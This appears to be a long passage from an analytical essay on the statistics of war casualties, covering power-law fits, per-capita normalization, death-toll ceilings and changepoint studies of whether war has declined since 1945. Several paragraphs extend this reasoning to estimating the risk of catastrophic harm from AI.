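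Clauset and colleagues did not include a mixture of power laws among the alternatives they compared. A larger sample may not reveal one either. The conflict intervals passed a modified version of the same test with about 1,900 intervals in the fitted range, although Okamoto and colleagues regard the pool as a mixture.

### Mixed causes in records of violence

*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) reports that Richardson found two power-law exponents in his data on deadly quarrels, about 2.4 for events from murders up to about 1,000 deaths and about 1.5 for larger ones. These appear to be density exponents, which would make the tail exponents 1.4 and 0.5.

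If the lower curve continued beyond 1,000 deaths, about one in 400,000 events of that size would reach ten million, compared with one in a hundred on the upper curve. Someone extrapolating only from murders, riots and small uprisings would therefore have underestimated the chance of a war on the scale of the World Wars about 4,000-fold.

A pool of two power laws should bend in this way, falling steeply at first and then more gently as the cause with the heavier tail begins to dominate. Murders and wars have different causes, so a mixture is a natural explanation. But a single process can also produce the bend if harm becomes harder to stop as it grows, and we cannot tell from the sizes alone which explanation is right.

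Pooling civil and interstate wars, which Clauset kept separate, creates the same problem at larger sizes. A change in the combined distribution could come from a change in either kind of war or in their proportions.

Even a single event can mix several processes. The Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China involved battles, famine, disease and other revolts. Fagan and colleagues cite a common estimate of 20 million deaths, though other estimates go as high as 70 million. The Correlates of War data list only about 111,000 battle deaths, all from the second phase of the war, and give no figure for the first. The common estimate is about 180 times the battle-death figure, partly because the two count different things. Battle deaths depend on the armies and how long they fight, whereas famine deaths depend on harvests, transport and relief. A catalogue that uses battle deaths for one war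 and total deaths for another mixes these processes, even if every entry is accurate. Cataloguers can also create patterns by joining or splitting events, as with the Mongol invasions.

### Dragon kings

In these examples the heavier cause blends smoothly into the pooled curve. Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crashes, proposed that some extreme events, which he calls "dragon kings", stand visibly apart from the curve. In his account, most events follow a power law, but a few of the largest come from an additional mechanism that amplifies them far beyond what the power law predicts. He also argues that this mechanism may give warning signs, which would make some extremes more predictable than ordinary events in a heavy tail.

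The simplest test compares the largest event with the second largest. Under a power law with tail exponent a, the chance that the largest is at least y times the second is y^(−a). An improbably large ratio is evidence of a dragon king. Sornette and Vladilen Pisarenko extended this test to several suspected dragon kings at once. They measure the gaps in size between events on a logarithmic scale, adjust them for rank, and compare the gaps between the largest events with the gaps between the rest.

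This test has almost no power for wars. Under a power law with a tail exponent of 0.53, there is a 5 percent chance that the largest war is at least 285 times as deadly as the second largest. A future war would therefore have to kill about 4.7 billion people in battle to count as an outlier relative to the Second World War at the 5 percent level. A war ten times as deadly as the Second World War would not count, because a ratio at least that large has a 30 percent chance under the power law.

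An analyst can also manipulate the test, intentionally or not, by looking at the data before deciding how many events to test as outliers. An analyst who does this will find dragon kings too often. The result also depends on the baseline, because an event that lies far outside a power law fitted to smaller events may be unremarkable under a fit with a higher minimum size or a heavier tail.

The sizes of interstate wars show no sign of a dragon king. Clauset found that the 51 largest, including both World Wars, were statistically indistinguishable from draws from a single power law (p = 0.78). Such tests are weak, so this is only modest evidence against a separate mechanism for the largest wars.

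In the timing data, Okamoto and colleagues found that their power-law fit became barely acceptable when they included intervals of up to about 25 years. They suspected that the gap between the World Wars was responsible, because many pairs of states, drawn in together by their alliances, stopped fighting and later resumed at almost the same time. The problem disappeared after they removed the 299 intervals connected with those wars. When they analysed the years 1900 to 1946 separately, they could reject the power law, with a p-value of 0.03. A separate mechanism was detectable in this case, but it produced a surplus of intervals of similar length rather than one isolated extreme, and the researchers had a historical reason to look for it there.

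### When pooling is justified

An analyst who wants only the total risk may not need to separate the causes. The expected number of events above a given size is the sum of the expected numbers from each cause. If every cause keeps the same rate and severity distribution, the sum also stays the same, and the analyst can estimate it directly from the pooled record. Cirillo and Taleb's use of a single tail for many kinds of conflict makes sense for this purpose, since they don't claim that the conflicts share a common process.

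Pooling also makes estimates more precise. The standard error of a tail exponent is approximately the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events. For 51 wars and an exponent of 0.53, it is about 0.07. Splitting those wars into two equal groups would raise it to about 0.10 in each. An analyst can always find some causes to separate, but separating every plausible one would soon leave too few events in each group to estimate anything.

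This defence works best within the range of sizes already on record. To extrapolate further, the analyst needs to fit only the largest events, where the cause with the heaviest tail dominates. In the two-cause catalogue, raising the threshold a hundredfold would lower the fitted exponent from 0.75 to about 0.50, which is correct for the largest events. But it would discard about 95 percent of the data, so the catalogue would need about 1,000 events to leave 50, the rough minimum that Clauset and colleagues suggest for a reliable estimate.

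A total can stay stable while the mix of causes behind it changes. Clauset suggests that the apparent constancy of interstate war since 1823 could be a coincidence of this kind. Europe's major powers became more peaceful after 1945, while conflicts became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and the two changes may have cancelled out. If so, a pooled forecast would stay accurate only while they kept cancelling out. AI poses a harder problem, because a record with no AI catastrophes gives them a share of zero, and a forecast based on that record is valid only if their share stays negligible.

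## Counting deaths in absolute numbers or per head

A catalogue of wars from different centuries spans periods with very different world populations. About 240 million people were alive when An Lushan, a general in Tang China, rebelled in 755, and about 2.3 billion during the Second World War. Analysts can compare the two wars by the number of deaths, or they can normalize by dividing each death toll by a reference quantity, usually the world population at the time.

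Cirillo and Taleb do both. To normalize, they convert each toll into its equivalent in the world of 2015:

rescaled toll = deaths × (7.2 billion / world population at the time)

The table applies this formula to their middle estimates for five conflicts.

| Conflict | Deaths | World population | Share killed | Rescaled toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boudicca's revolt, 60–61 | 75,000 | 195 million | 0.04% | 2.8 million |
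| Three Kingdoms, 220–280 | 38 million | 202 million | 18.8% | 1,350 million |
| An Lushan's rebellion, 755–763 | 13 million | 240 million | 5.4% | 390 million |
| First World War | 15 million | 1,777 million | 0.9% | 63 million |
| Second World War | 73 million | 2,307 million | 3.2% | 228 million |

The Second World War killed more than five times as many people as An Lushan's rebellion but a smaller share of the world's population, so ranking them by deaths per head reverses their order.

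This reversal depends on a very uncertain number. Estimates of the rebellion's death toll range from 8 to 36 million, and The Wilson Quarterly's *Peace on Earth* uses the highest, which it says was two-thirds of the Chinese empire's population. Cirillo and Taleb explain that scholars long inferred the losses from a fall in the tax census, which may partly reflect a loss of surveyors and tax collectors. They think the real toll could be a tenth of 13 million. A toll of 1.3 million would rescale to 39 million, below both World Wars. The rebellion ranks above the Second World War only if it killed at least 7.6 million people.

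Adjusting for population can also change how whole centuries rank. GiveWell (2015) calculated deaths from major atrocities per head and found that the thirteenth and seventeenth centuries look at least as bloody as the twentieth. It warned that the result is very sensitive to imprecise estimates for a very small number of events.

### Moral weight and prediction

The best-known defender of per-capita figures is the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* argues that violence has declined. Harris asked him in *Twilight of Violence* (2011) whether the measure was fair, and Pinker replied that a larger population contains more potential murderers and despots. He argued that if the number of victims stays the same while the population grows, something important must have changed to let the extra people live free of violence.

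Pinker's other arguments are moral. If only absolute numbers mattered, halving a population while its murder rate stayed the same would be better than cutting the murder rate by a third. Every birth would also be an evil, because the child might become a victim. He prefers to ask how likely a person alive in a given era was to suffer violence.

Epstein, in *Book Review*, objected to being content with a decrease that is only relative to population. In a passage that Cirillo and Taleb quote, he remarks that by Pinker's logic two million war deaths in 2050 would be satisfactory if the world then had nine billion people. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in The Dish's *Violence In The Absolute* (2011), said he might prefer a weighted average of the absolute and per-head measures, because the murder of six million Jews would not be half as violent in a world with twice as many people.

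Most of this dispute is about how bad a given amount of violence is. Forecasters need to know how often events of a given size occur, and only Pinker's point about potential murderers and despots addresses that. His claim that more people produce proportionally more violence is empirical, and one can doubt it while accepting his view that individual risk is what matters morally.

Clauset doubts that a war's death toll should be divided by world population. He argues that doing so assumes people contribute to violence independently and with equal probability, wherever they live. On that assumption, doubling Canada's population would proportionally increase the violence of a war in Yemen. He also points out that population has grown so much over two centuries that dividing by it nearly always produces an apparent decline, even if wars have not changed in absolute terms.

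A small extension of the power-law model gives the size of this effect. Suppose that wars begin at a constant rate and that a war's death toll X depends on world population P as

X = P^β × S

where S comes from a power law with tail exponent a that never changes. If β is 0, population has no effect on the size of wars. If β is 1, tolls grow in proportion to population, as the per-capita measure assumes. The chance that a war kills at least a fixed number of people is then proportional to P^(aβ), and the chance that it kills at least a fixed share of humanity is proportional to P^(−a(1−β)).

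World population has roughly quadrupled since 1914. With Clauset's tail exponent of 0.53 for interstate wars, a fourfold increase has these effects:

| β | Chance that a war kills at least a fixed number | Chance that a war kills at least a fixed share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | falls by 52% |
| 0.5 | rises by 44% | falls by 31% |
| 1 | rises by 109% | unchanged |

The per-capita figures fall whenever β is below 1, even though the process that generates S has stayed the same. Individuals do face less risk from each war, but the fall doesn't show that people, governments or international relations have become more peaceful.

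### How deaths grow with population

In a 2017 study, the anthropologist Rahul Oka and his colleagues examined more than 400 conflicts involving 295 societies, some as early as 2500 BC, according to the news site Inverse. They found that larger societies put a smaller share of their people into armies and lose a smaller share in war. Oka thinks this is because a very large society cannot maintain an army in proportion to its size. He contrasts this with North Korea, a fairly small country where about 20 percent of citizens belong to what he calls the war group.

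In that study's abstract, reproduced in New Savanna (2018), Oka and his colleagues report no difference in lethality between small societies and states once they account for this scaling. Kissel, in *War, what is it good for?*, reports the same for the number of people involved in conflict. He specifies that the comparison covers small societies observed during conflicts and states that were fighting or preparing to fight. We therefore cannot use it to estimate how often either kind of society goes to war.

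Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt used a smaller and stranger sample, described in *Modern civilization doesn't diminish violence* (2017), of 11 chimpanzee communities, 24 human societies without states, 19 countries that fought in the First World War and 22 that fought in the Second. The average percentage killed each year fell as population rose, among both humans and chimpanzees. Vridar's *Challenging Steven Pinker's Better Angels View of Human Nature* (2019) quotes a further result, that the number of chimpanzees killed was unrelated to community size, so β would be about 0 for chimpanzees.

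Pinker rejected the inference from these figures. In Science News' *Scientists battle over whether violence has declined over time*, he said that the Soviet Union lost nearly 1 percent of its people a year in the Second World War and India almost none, mainly because India was thousands of miles from the main fighting. He added in Scientific American's *Steven Pinker* that total deaths in the First World War sample seem to decrease with population size, which would be an odd law of scaling. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham accepted that average battle-death rates tend to fall in larger populations, but agreed with Pinker that many societies without states have been more violent than states.

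Pinker's point about India is fair, but it also counts against dividing by world population. If distance kept hundreds of millions of Indians out of the main fighting, they did not contribute to the war's toll as much as Soviet citizens did.

The two studies make it likely that β is below 1 when P is the population of a society at war. They do not measure how the size of the largest wars depends on the population of the whole world, the figure most long-run comparisons use. In *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker argues for using world population because estimates for smaller areas in the distant past are less reliable, and because an analyst could change the results by choosing between a city, a country and a continent. These are good practical reasons to fix one divisor in advance, but they do not show that world population is the right one.

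Clauset thinks a realistic divisor would have to account for alliances, distance, political stability, democracy and trade as well as population. Building one would mean modelling the process that generates wars.

### One set of wars, two conclusions

van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, applied both measures to the same 570 wars, civil and interstate, from 1816 to 2007. He considered each year from 1859 to 1970 as a possible turning point and asked whether the share of wars above a given size fell afterwards.

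Van Weezel used a Bayesian method. He estimated a probability distribution for the share of large wars from the wars before the turning point, then updated it with the later wars. He drew 10,000 values from each distribution and calculated the fraction of draws in which the updated value was lower. He called this fraction the probability of a decline and averaged it over several war sizes.

Following guidance written for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, he called a decline likely if the average exceeded 0.66. With raw battle deaths, the average never exceeds 0.37. When each toll is divided by world population in the year the war began, the average passes 0.66 for a turning point in 1940 and stays above it for every later year, with 1947 as the most likely date. Other researchers have used more elaborate methods to look for such turning points.

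Both numbers are less informative than they look. If nothing had changed, the updated value would still be lower in about half of the draws, and 0.66 is only moderately above that. The updated distribution also still includes the earlier wars, which makes any real difference look smaller.

One of the nine war sizes in the raw average is 1,000 deaths, the minimum for entering the data. Every war in the data is at least that large, so the probability of a decline at that size is necessarily zero. Without it, the raw average would peak at about 0.42. The normalized average has no such zero, so the two averages are not strictly comparable.

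Van Weezel also used the wars up to 1946 to predict the sizes of later ones. On normalized data, the share of wars above most sizes was only about half of what he predicted. Population growth alone could produce much of this gap. World population was about 1.4 billion in the middle of his earlier period and about 4.2 billion in the middle of the later one. If β is 0 and the tail exponent is 0.53, a threefold increase in population would cut the share of wars above a given per-capita size to 56 percent of its earlier value. This calculation is rough because the exponent comes from interstate wars and his data include many civil wars.

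Absolute death tolls that stay flat as population grows therefore have two possible explanations. Population may have little effect on how large wars become, or population growth may raise tolls while a real move toward peace lowers them. We cannot tell which is right from the tolls alone, and the two explanations lead to different forecasts if population growth slows or the move toward peace reverses.

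Rescaling past death tolls by population can also make the future look more dangerous. In Cirillo and Taleb's raw data, conflicts with at least 5 million deaths are 93 years apart on average, and those with at least 50 million are 346 years apart. After rescaling, the gaps shrink to 35 and 104 years because many old conflicts now pass the thresholds. The tail exponent barely changes, from 0.67 to 0.63. A forecaster who uses rescaled tolls and assumes stationarity will therefore expect conflicts of these sizes about three times as often, although the same rescaling makes the past look worse than the present.

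### Tolls that cannot exceed the population

World population also sets the ceiling in Cirillo and Taleb's method for keeping the average death toll finite. They convert each toll y into a new value z:

z = L − H ln((H − y) / (H − L))

Here H is the ceiling of 7.2 billion, L is the minimum toll in the analysis and ln is the natural logarithm. As y approaches H, the fraction inside the logarithm approaches zero, so z grows without limit.

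The last column of the table shows how much the ceiling lowers the chance of reaching each toll, compared with a power law with the same tail exponent (0.63) but no ceiling.

| Share of humanity killed | Toll y | Converted value z | Reduction in the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% (Second World War) | 228 million | 232 million | 1% |
| 18.8% (Three Kingdoms) | 1.35 billion | 1.50 billion | 6% |
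| 50% | 3.6 billion | 5.0 billion | 19% |
| 90% | 6.5 billion | 16.6 billion | 45% |
| 99% | 7.1 billion | 33.2 billion | 62% |

The conversion therefore hardly affects the fitted exponent or the estimated chance of another war like the Second World War, but it does affect the average toll and estimates for tolls close to extinction. For conflicts with a rescaled toll above 145,000, Cirillo and Taleb calculate an average of 36.9 million deaths, compared with 17.7 million in the data. Raising the ceiling to 9 billion increases their average only to 40.4 million, so the result does not depend much on the exact ceiling.

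The shape of the curve near the ceiling is much less certain. Cirillo and Taleb chose a convenient function, and another function with the same ceiling could give a quite different probability that a conflict kills 90 percent of humanity. We can't tell from the data which function is right, because no conflict in them killed more than 19 percent.

Their main calculation also depends on normalization. The ceiling is today's population, so they convert tolls that have been rescaled to that population. Each old conflict's rescaled toll is the same fraction of the ceiling as its actual toll was of the world population at the time. They repeated the analysis with raw tolls and again found that the average in the data was too low, by a factor of at least 1.6.

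### Deaths per war or per year

After choosing a divisor, an analyst still has to decide what counts as one observation. Vasco Grilo and Stephen Clare, who have both estimated the chance that a war will kill everyone, disagreed about this. Clare used a power law for battle deaths per war, fitted by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, and put the chance at about 1 percent this century. Grilo used deaths per year. He divided combatant deaths in each year from 1816 to 2014 by world population and fitted curves to the worst tenth of the years.

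Grilo argued that extinction requires deaths to exceed births. Humanity could survive a war that killed 8 billion people over a century, as many as are alive today, if enough children were born in the meantime. World population grew by almost 5 percent between 1939 and 1945, while 17.8 million combatants died. Those deaths were 0.78 percent of the 1939 population, but the figure for the worst single year in his data was only 0.15 percent.

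Clare objected that the years of a long war are not independent of each other. We learn much less about how often terrible wars occur from six terrible years of one war than from six separate wars. Counting each war once gives data closer to the independent draws that the statistical methods assume.

Both arguments have merit, because Grilo's unit is closer to the definition of extinction and Clare's is closer to the process that produces wars. But the choice of unit made little difference here. Clare's estimate works out at 0.0124 percent a year, and a power law fitted to Grilo's yearly shares gives 0.0122 percent. The agreement is probably partly luck, since the calculations use different data and Grilo had to assume that combatants are half of all war deaths.

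The choice of curve changed the estimate far more. Grilo tried 111 types of distribution and took the median of the 100 that fitted best, which gave an annual chance of about 6 in 100 trillion, about two billion times lower than Clare's. The mean of the same 100 was 0.13 percent, ten times higher than Clare's.

### A divisor for AI harm

Analysts of AI harm have more possible divisors than analysts of war, but no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate β for any of them. They therefore have to choose a divisor based on how AI would cause the harm.

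Dividing deaths by population assumes that the toll grows in proportion to the population. This could suit a disease designed with the help of AI, since everyone it reaches could die and can infect others. It would suit an attack on electricity grids less well, because the toll would depend mainly on how many people each grid serves and how quickly engineers could restore power.

The number of connected AI systems is a better candidate for the denominator if harm begins in the systems themselves, but the right form depends on how they fail. If each fails independently, failures grow in proportion to the number of systems. If a fault can pass between any two systems, the number of possible routes grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. Clauset describes the same problem in war statistics, where dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of states makes war seem to become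 rarer if pairs do not generate wars independently. If all the systems share one fault, adding more may leave the frequency of failures unchanged and make each failure larger.

Incident rates are often calculated by dividing by the amount of use, such as the number of tasks that AI systems carry out. This treats every use as an occasion for disaster with the same small probability, as in Richardson's model of how wars begin. Dividing by use therefore makes sense for the number of events but not for their size. If use grows tenfold and serious incidents grow fourfold, the risk per use falls by 60 percent, which is good news for someone deciding whether to use the system, but the world has four times as many serious incidents.

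To estimate total risk, a forecaster has to multiply the rate per use by the expected amount of use. Estimating the severity distribution requires separate assumptions about how far a failure can spread through connected systems and how many people it can reach. World population is then only the upper limit on deaths, and the forecaster doesn't have to assume that everyone contributes equally to the danger.

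## Whether the statistics of war have changed over time

War is the best-documented test of whether the statistics of catastrophe stay the same while the world changes. Historians have estimated the deaths in hundreds of wars. Over the past two centuries, armies went from muskets to nuclear weapons, and the number of states and people grew enormously. If changes on that scale altered the process that produces wars, we should be able to see it in the record.

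A record of wars is stationary only if wars arrive at a constant rate, their severity follows a constant distribution, and their sizes do not depend on the gaps between them, as the statistician Nils Lid Hjort explains in a post for the University of Oslo. Researchers who disagree about whether war has changed are often testing different ones of these conditions.

### Tests that find no change

The sizes of Clauset's 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003 fit Richardson's model comfortably. The gaps between outbreaks, which ranged from 0 to 18 years, also fit, but their p-value of 0.13 was close to the usual cutoff of 0.1.

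He then looked at the large wars, the quarter with at least 26,625 battle deaths. They are spread very unevenly over time.

| Period | Large wars that began | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

The historian John Lewis Gaddis named the last of these periods the "long peace", meaning that the great powers avoided fighting each other, not that there was no war. Clauset calls the middle period the "great violence".

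To find out how surprising these periods are, Clauset simulated many histories in which the process that generates wars never changes. Each kept the actual starting years of the 95 wars but drew every war's size at random from the 95 historical sizes. In 62.2 percent of the simulated histories, there was a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, as in the long peace. In 10.7 percent, there were ten or more large wars within 27 years, as in the great violence. An unchanging process would therefore produce a long peace more often than not, and a great violence occasionally. Two other versions of the simulation led to the same conclusions.

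This is a lenient test, because a simulated lull counts wherever in the 181 years it falls. According to Fagan and colleagues, Michael Spagat and Steven Pinker objected that concluding war did not change after 1945 requires comparing the periods immediately before and after. Clauset's counts allow a rough comparison, with five of the 24 large wars falling in the last 64 years. If the wars were scattered at random over the 181 years, the chance of five or fewer falling in that period would be about 10 percent. That is much more suggestive of a change than 62 percent, but it overstates the evidence, because people chose the dividing line after seeing where the large wars fell.

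The same calculation without the years 1914 to 1939 gives a chance of about 45 percent. So large wars were nearly as rare between 1823 and 1913 as they have been since 1940, and most of the difference between the periods before and after 1940 comes from the years 1914 to 1939.

Clauset and the political scientist Bear Braumoeller also each fitted separate power laws to the wars before and after the Second World War. Neither could reject the hypothesis that the two periods have the same exponent. Clauset's results do not rule out a change in the process, but he argues that any change cannot have been dramatic. He estimates that the long peace would have to last about another century to become statistically significant.

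Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar conclusion from a much longer record. They tested timing only on the 504 of their 565 conflicts that took place after 1500, because so many earlier conflicts are missing. If large conflicts arrive at a constant rate, the gaps between them should follow an exponential distribution, one gap should not help to predict the next, and equal periods should be equally likely to contain any given conflict. The data were consistent with all three predictions. The tail exponent for conflict size was also nearly the same after 1500 (0.71) as over the whole two thousand years (0.67).

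They argue against reading much into the quiet since 1945. The gaps between conflicts with at least 5 million deaths typically differed from their 93-year average by more than a century. If such conflicts occurred at a constant average rate of one every 93 years, a 60-year period would have about a 52 percent chance of passing without one.

However, that average covers two thousand years, including the centuries with the worst records and the smallest populations. If the recent rate were twice the average, the chance of 60 quiet years would be 28 percent. Missing records also complicate the finding of no trend since 1500. Historians have probably recorded a larger share of recent conflicts than of older ones, so a constant number of recorded conflicts could mean that the real number fell.

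Cirillo and Taleb write in one passage that the data are neither for nor against a structural change in violence, and in another that humanity has been as violent as usual for 500 years. Their tests support only the first claim, because failing to detect a change does not show that there was none.

### Tests that find a change

Fagan and colleagues looked directly for dates when the distribution of war sizes changed. Their algorithm divides a series of wars into segments and adds a dividing line only if it improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. They did not specify the number or dates of these changes in advance because they feared this would impose a modern view of which moments mattered. They ran the algorithm with two penalties for complexity and had most confidence in the changes found with both.

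Their main data set was the full Correlates of War collection, which covers interstate, civil and colonial wars, and wars between non-state groups. Using raw death tolls, they found changepoints just before the First World War and just after the Second. When they divided the tolls by world population, they also found two less certain changepoints, in 1883 and 1994. Results from a second data set, compiled by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch, were broadly similar, with further changes around 1840 and in the mid-1930s. The clearest change in that data set was in 1994, in the tolls divided by population.

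Across their analyses, Fagan and colleagues are most confident about changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the World Wars. They also report changes around the 1830s and 1994, and suggest that the first may reflect the breakdown of the diplomatic order established after Napoleon and the second the end of the Cold War. They found no changepoint in wars between non-state groups. This makes it less likely that the method simply finds changes everywhere, but it does not establish that the method is reliable.

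The two main dates, about 1910 and 1950, mark off a period of great violence that also stands out in Clauset's counts, so they conflict with his results less than they first appear to. The remaining disagreement is over whether an unchanging process could have produced that violence.

*Pi-Change* (Jacobs and Chen, 2026) reanalysed the Correlates of War data with a method that takes historical knowledge into account. Its algorithm was made less likely to place a changepoint far from 1914 or 1939, the years the World Wars began. It selected 1913 and 1946 and dropped several other dates that an ordinary algorithm had selected. This adds little independent support, since the wars are the same ones Fagan and colleagues used and the method favours dates near the World Wars by design. The second break does show that the algorithm could depart from 1939, since it falls seven years later.

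Céline Cunen, Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård searched for a single changepoint in the interstate wars that Clauset had used, but modelled the sizes of all the wars instead of only those in the tail. PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* reports an early result from 2018 that placed the clearest break in 1965. The later published analysis favoured 1950, the start of the Korean War. Hjort told Apollon, a research magazine, that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that the periods before and after the break clearly differed whichever date was used.

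Nygård told Science Norway that wars after the Korean War killed a quarter as many people as wars before it. That ratio would be weak evidence of a change if it compares average death tolls, because the two World Wars dominate any average for the earlier period and one war of that size after 1950 would have reversed the ratio.

In 2020, Spagat and Stijn van Weezel considered only 1945 and 1950 as possible break dates. They found a shift toward smaller wars from 1950, but only when they divided battle deaths by world population. In the study of 570 wars discussed above, van Weezel also found a likely decline only in the population-adjusted figures.

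*After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, makes the strongest claim of a decline. They use Project Mars, a newer catalogue of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, defined as direct battles between military organisations that killed at least 500 people on the battlefield. They find that conventional wars began much less often after 1950. The evidence remains strong when they count only wars with more than the median number of battlefield deaths, and becomes stronger still when they measure size relative to world population.

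### Why the answers differ

These studies are less contradictory than their conclusions suggest, because they ask different questions about different wars.

| Study | Wars | What the researchers tested | Break date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | 95 interstate wars, 1823–2003 | Whether a constant process could produce such lulls and bursts | None | No detectable change |
| Cirillo and Taleb | 504 conflicts since 1500 | Timing | None | No trend |
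| Fagan and colleagues | Wars of several kinds since 1816 | Sizes | Any number, at any date | About 1910 and 1950, less firmly the 1830s and 1994 |
| Cunen, Hjort and Nygård | 95 interstate wars | Sizes | One, at any date | 1965 at first, later 1950 |
| Spagat and van Weezel | Wars of several kinds since 1816 | Sizes | 1945 or 1950 | 1950, relative to population only |
| Spagat and colleagues | 252 conventional wars, 1800–2011 | How often wars begin | 1950 | Fewer wars |

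The choice of wars probably matters most. For the years before the First World War, the interstate catalogue includes a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. Spagat and colleagues count 38 wars in it between 1816 and 1913, of which 16 were purely European and 10 involved no Europeans. The catalogue lists none in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa, although European powers were conquering much of both. It also leaves out the American, Russian, Spanish and Chinese civil wars.

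Most of the wars that Project Mars adds took place in the nineteenth century. Including them makes the past look more violent and the years since 1950 more peaceful by comparison. Starting in 1800 also adds the Napoleonic Wars, which the interstate catalogue omits. Those wars strengthen the case that war has declined, but they also show that violent periods had come and gone before.

The newer catalogue is also limited, because it covers only conventional wars. If fighting moved from battles between armies to insurgencies, conventional wars would become rarer even if war as a whole did not. Spagat and colleagues accept this and claim a decline only in conventional war. They add that they know of no purely unconventional war with enough battle deaths to rank among the ten largest. Cirillo and Taleb count much more broadly, including civilian deaths and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao.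 Mao's regime falls within the supposed long peace.

A study that tests only the sizes of wars can also miss a change in their timing, and vice versa. Fagan and colleagues used starting dates only to put the wars in order, so if wars of every size had become half as common after 1950, they would not have detected it. Spagat and colleagues found their clearest change in how often wars begin, which the changepoint studies of war sizes did not examine.

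Fixing a break date in advance makes a real change easier to detect, but only if the date comes from somewhere other than the data. Spagat and colleagues chose 1950 partly because earlier studies of many of the same wars had pointed to it. They also give a historical reason, arguing that the United States and the Soviet Union learned from the Korean War that trying to overturn the existing order by force was disastrous and that a war could be kept limited.

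Some historians and political scientists had called the Korean War a turning point decades before anyone ran these tests, which makes the choice of 1950 less arbitrary. Their work gives less indication of whether wars should have become more or less frequent afterwards. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1980 that the Korean War brought high defence budgets, large armies in Europe and anti-Communist commitments around the world. Those changes would explain an increase in wars after 1950 just as well as a decrease.

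Clauset's result for 1914 to 1939 depends partly on how cataloguers split or join wars, because his simulation treats the sizes of wars as independent. If several of the ten large wars in that period grew out of the same breakdown of international order, the ten are weaker evidence of a change than ten unrelated wars would be.

An error in a single entry can matter too. The Correlates of War death toll for the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s makes that war the third-largest in the interstate catalogue. Spagat and colleagues report that the toll is too high by at least a factor of two, which makes the long peace look more violent than it was.

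The evidence makes it unlikely that the statistics of war as a whole have been strictly stationary. Two different methods single out the years around the World Wars, and a catalogue with better coverage of the world outside Europe shows fewer conventional wars since 1950. There is much less evidence that the tail of the size distribution for interstate wars has changed shape, and extrapolating to very large wars depends mostly on that shape.

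### Wars since 2011

None of these data sets extends past 2015, and the interstate data end in 2003 or 2007, so they leave out Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the war in Tigray, the war in Gaza that began in 2023 and the current war in Sudan. Even the 2025 study of escalation by Clauset and colleagues takes its interstate war sizes from the list that ends in 2003. As of late 2026, no published test of stationarity across wars appears to include these four conflicts.

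How much the wars in Ukraine, Tigray and Sudan would change the results again depends on which wars count. Only the war in Ukraine is clearly between two recognised states, while Tigray and Sudan are mainly civil wars. Clauset's long-run rate implies about 2.9 large interstate wars between 2004 and 2025, and the lower rate since 1940 implies about 1.7. If Ukraine were the only one, that count would be about twice as likely under the lower rate. This is slight evidence for a lasting decline, even though the period contains a very large war. A catalogue like Project Mars, which does not require both sides to be states, could include more of these conflicts and might provide evidence against a lasting decline.

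Recent research has looked instead at events within single wars. Abdou and Johnson (2026), in *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, studied the number of deaths in individual attacks and battles between January 2023 and late summer 2025. They cite a similar study from 2025 on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, including the war in Gaza.

Their work builds on a theory in which fighters repeatedly join into larger groups and scatter when threatened. If large groups hold together well, as in a regular army, the theory predicts a density exponent near 1.5 for deaths per event. If they break up easily, as in a guerrilla war, it predicts one near 3.5. In Yemen and Syria, the density exponent was mostly between 2.5 and 3.5, equivalent to a tail exponent of 1.5 to 2.5. The density exponent tended to fall during major crises before the largest battles.

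If the theory is right, the severity distribution changes within a single war as the fighters reorganise. But Abdou and Johnson assumed a power law without comparing it to other distributions, and they stress that the casualty reports are poor. Their results also concern the sizes of events within a war, so we can't infer from them whether wars themselves have become larger or smaller.

### Why interstate war might look so stable

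Clauset says he has no explanation for the stability of interstate war. Population, the number of states, trade, communication, public health and weapons have all changed hugely since 1823, yet the number and size of wars fit a model in which nothing changes.

The record of large wars is puzzling partly because it is described as stable. Large wars began about half as often after 1940 as before, but the tests could not distinguish that difference from chance, so the underlying rate may have halved or not changed at all. We still need to explain why two centuries of upheaval did not change the frequency or size of large wars by a factor of ten or more, which would be hard to miss.

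One of Clauset's two possible explanations is that several trends changed the risk of war in opposite directions and roughly cancelled out. He notes that many measures of violence have fallen, while others, such as terrorism and military disputes short of war, seem to have risen.

A constant number of wars could result from opposing trends, such as growth in the number of states and a fall in the risk of war between any two of them. If the number of states grew from 50 to 200, the number of pairs that could fight each other would rise from 1,225 to 19,900. A constant number of wars would mean that the risk for each pair had fallen by a factor of about 16. But the constant total alone is not enough to infer that fall, because most pairs of distant states may never have had any real prospect of fighting. A convincing test would have to measure the opposing trends separately and show that they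 are similar in size.

Medicine provides better evidence that such trends exist. Spagat and colleagues discuss work by Tanisha Fazal and Paul Poast, who argue that military doctors now save many soldiers who would once have died. Battle deaths could therefore stay level while the total number of people wounded or killed rose, and some wars would drop out of the catalogue because they had fewer than 1,000 battle deaths. Spagat and colleagues agree that this has happened, at least in rich countries, but they see saving lives as part of why war became less deadly.

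Disease had an even larger effect. In every American war before the Second World War, infectious disease killed more American military personnel than the enemy did. A series of battle deaths excludes those losses and therefore their decline, so the stability that puzzles Clauset partly results from what the catalogue counts. Total deaths among soldiers might show a clear change over the same period.

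His other explanation is that growing peace in Europe and more frequent wars elsewhere cancelled out. Gaps in the interstate catalogue weaken this explanation. Most African and Asian societies were not recognised as states in the nineteenth century, so the catalogue excluded their wars until they gained recognition. Some of the apparent increase in wars in Africa and Asia must therefore come from the rule for inclusion.

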